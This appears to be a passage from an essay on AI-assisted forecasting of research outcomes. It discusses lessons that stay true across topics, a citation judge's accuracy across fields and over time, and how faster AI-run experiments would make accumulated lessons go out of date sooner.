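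A forecaster might instead learn principles that outlast particular topics. For example, "neural networks improve with more data and computing power" would have been a useful lesson both before and after 2012, whereas "neural networks do worse than other methods" stopped being true. Much of the apparent change in which research pays off may come from circumstances missing from the record, such as the price of chips. A model given those circumstances would have a better chance of predicting the change, although it would still have to learn which ones matter.

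The citation judge gives this idea mixed support. Tong and colleagues trained a version of the Qwen2.5-32B judge only on computer science papers, and it did as well in mathematics and physics as the version trained on every field, so some of what it learned was evidently general. But the version trained on every field lost almost eight points on papers from 2025, so learning something that applies across fields doesn't guarantee accuracy a year later.

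AI-run experiments could shorten the wait for new labels, at least in small-scale AI research, where scores arrive within hours. They help less with ideas that succeed only at large scale. For example, quick tests on the small image collections of 2005 might well have seemed to confirm that neural networks were a poor choice.

Faster experiments also make existing lessons go out of date sooner. In the slow field described earlier, a laboratory that learned 20 lessons a year and lost a tenth of its accumulated lessons each year ended up with 200. If AI raised the new lessons to 100 a year but half of the total now went out of date each year, the laboratory would still have 200. Those lessons would be more recent, and almost nothing in the older literature would still apply.
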